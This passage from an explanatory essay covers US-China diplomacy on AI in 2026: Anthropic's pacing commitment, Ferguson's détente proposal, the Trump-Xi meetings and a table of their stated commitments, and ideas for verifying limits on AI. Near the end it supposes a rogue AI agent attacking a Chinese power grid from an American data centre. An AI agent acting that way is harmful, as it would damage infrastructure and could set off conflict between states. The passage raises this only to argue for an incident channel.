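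On 30 November the follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), committed Anthropic to waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was scathing about the 14 days. He compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei proposes to slow down slightly when he ought to stop.

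The offer is small even by Amodei's own rule. Six weeks is about a quarter of a six-month lead, so American companies could slow down considerably more before China caught up. Anthropic is probably constrained by other American companies rather than by China, since they would pass it much sooner.

Some steps need no agreement. The United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, during the Cold War because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for it too. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control in the same way. Those methods might also help a rival build more useful products, so governments would have to choose what to share.

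### Ferguson's proposal for détente

Ferguson wants the two governments to make a deal before there is a crisis. He points out that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in missiles, which took until the 1970s. He argues that China has a reason to negotiate now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. The United States has reasons too, because it spends more on interest than on defence and is short of munitions after the war with Iran. He proposes that the two countries use their joint control of advanced AI to keep Mythos-level models from everyone else, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb.

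China's weaker position might equally persuade it to wait. A government that expects to catch up within a year has little reason to accept limits that would leave it behind, as Soviet leaders understood. The deal would also have to come quickly, because Chinese developers may soon match Mythos Preview and usually let anyone download their models. Unlike uranium, which two governments can lock up, a model can't be recalled once people have copied it. An agreement about models that don't exist yet would be more likely to succeed.

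### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing meeting led to a new board for trade disputes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Ferguson doubted that the meeting had reassured Xi about AI.

The Washington meeting produced the year's most concrete results on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November. China's foreign ministry said the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication.

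Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led China by at least a year. Most measurements suggest a smaller lead. But if Trump was right, the country had more room to slow down than Amodei had assumed.

Xi said in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not released its own account when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly afterwards. Trump said he and Xi had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in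 military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

| Commitment | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| A channel for AI-related incidents | Both governments' statements, September |
| A dialogue on AI | Both governments' statements, September |
| A memorandum on military crisis communication | China's statement, September |
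| Keeping AI under human control | China's account, November |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump's remarks, November |
| Humans involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks, November |

None of these commitments limits what either country may build. The written American position on military AI is, if anything, less substantial than it was two years earlier. In May 2024 the two governments held their first official meeting on AI, in Geneva, but it did not lead to regular talks. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published their statement.

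The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. If a rogue AI agent attacked a Chinese power grid from an American data centre, Beijing might take it for an act of war, and a warning from Washington could stop retaliation. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline for similar reasons in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. This was nine years before they first agreed to limit their missiles.

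The two countries competed over chips throughout, and each government can describe its own measures as defensive. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department announced its rules against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies abroad. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China could again restrict exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which American industry needs.

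IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the AI dialogue to go further and produce joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI's abilities and ways to verify that both sides follow them. In July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to prepare for this kind of coordination. Large data centres and chips are the easiest to check, because developers need so many of them. But algorithms keep improving, and Rendall and colleagues expect that superintelligence will eventually need only widely available hardware, which would be much harder to monitor.
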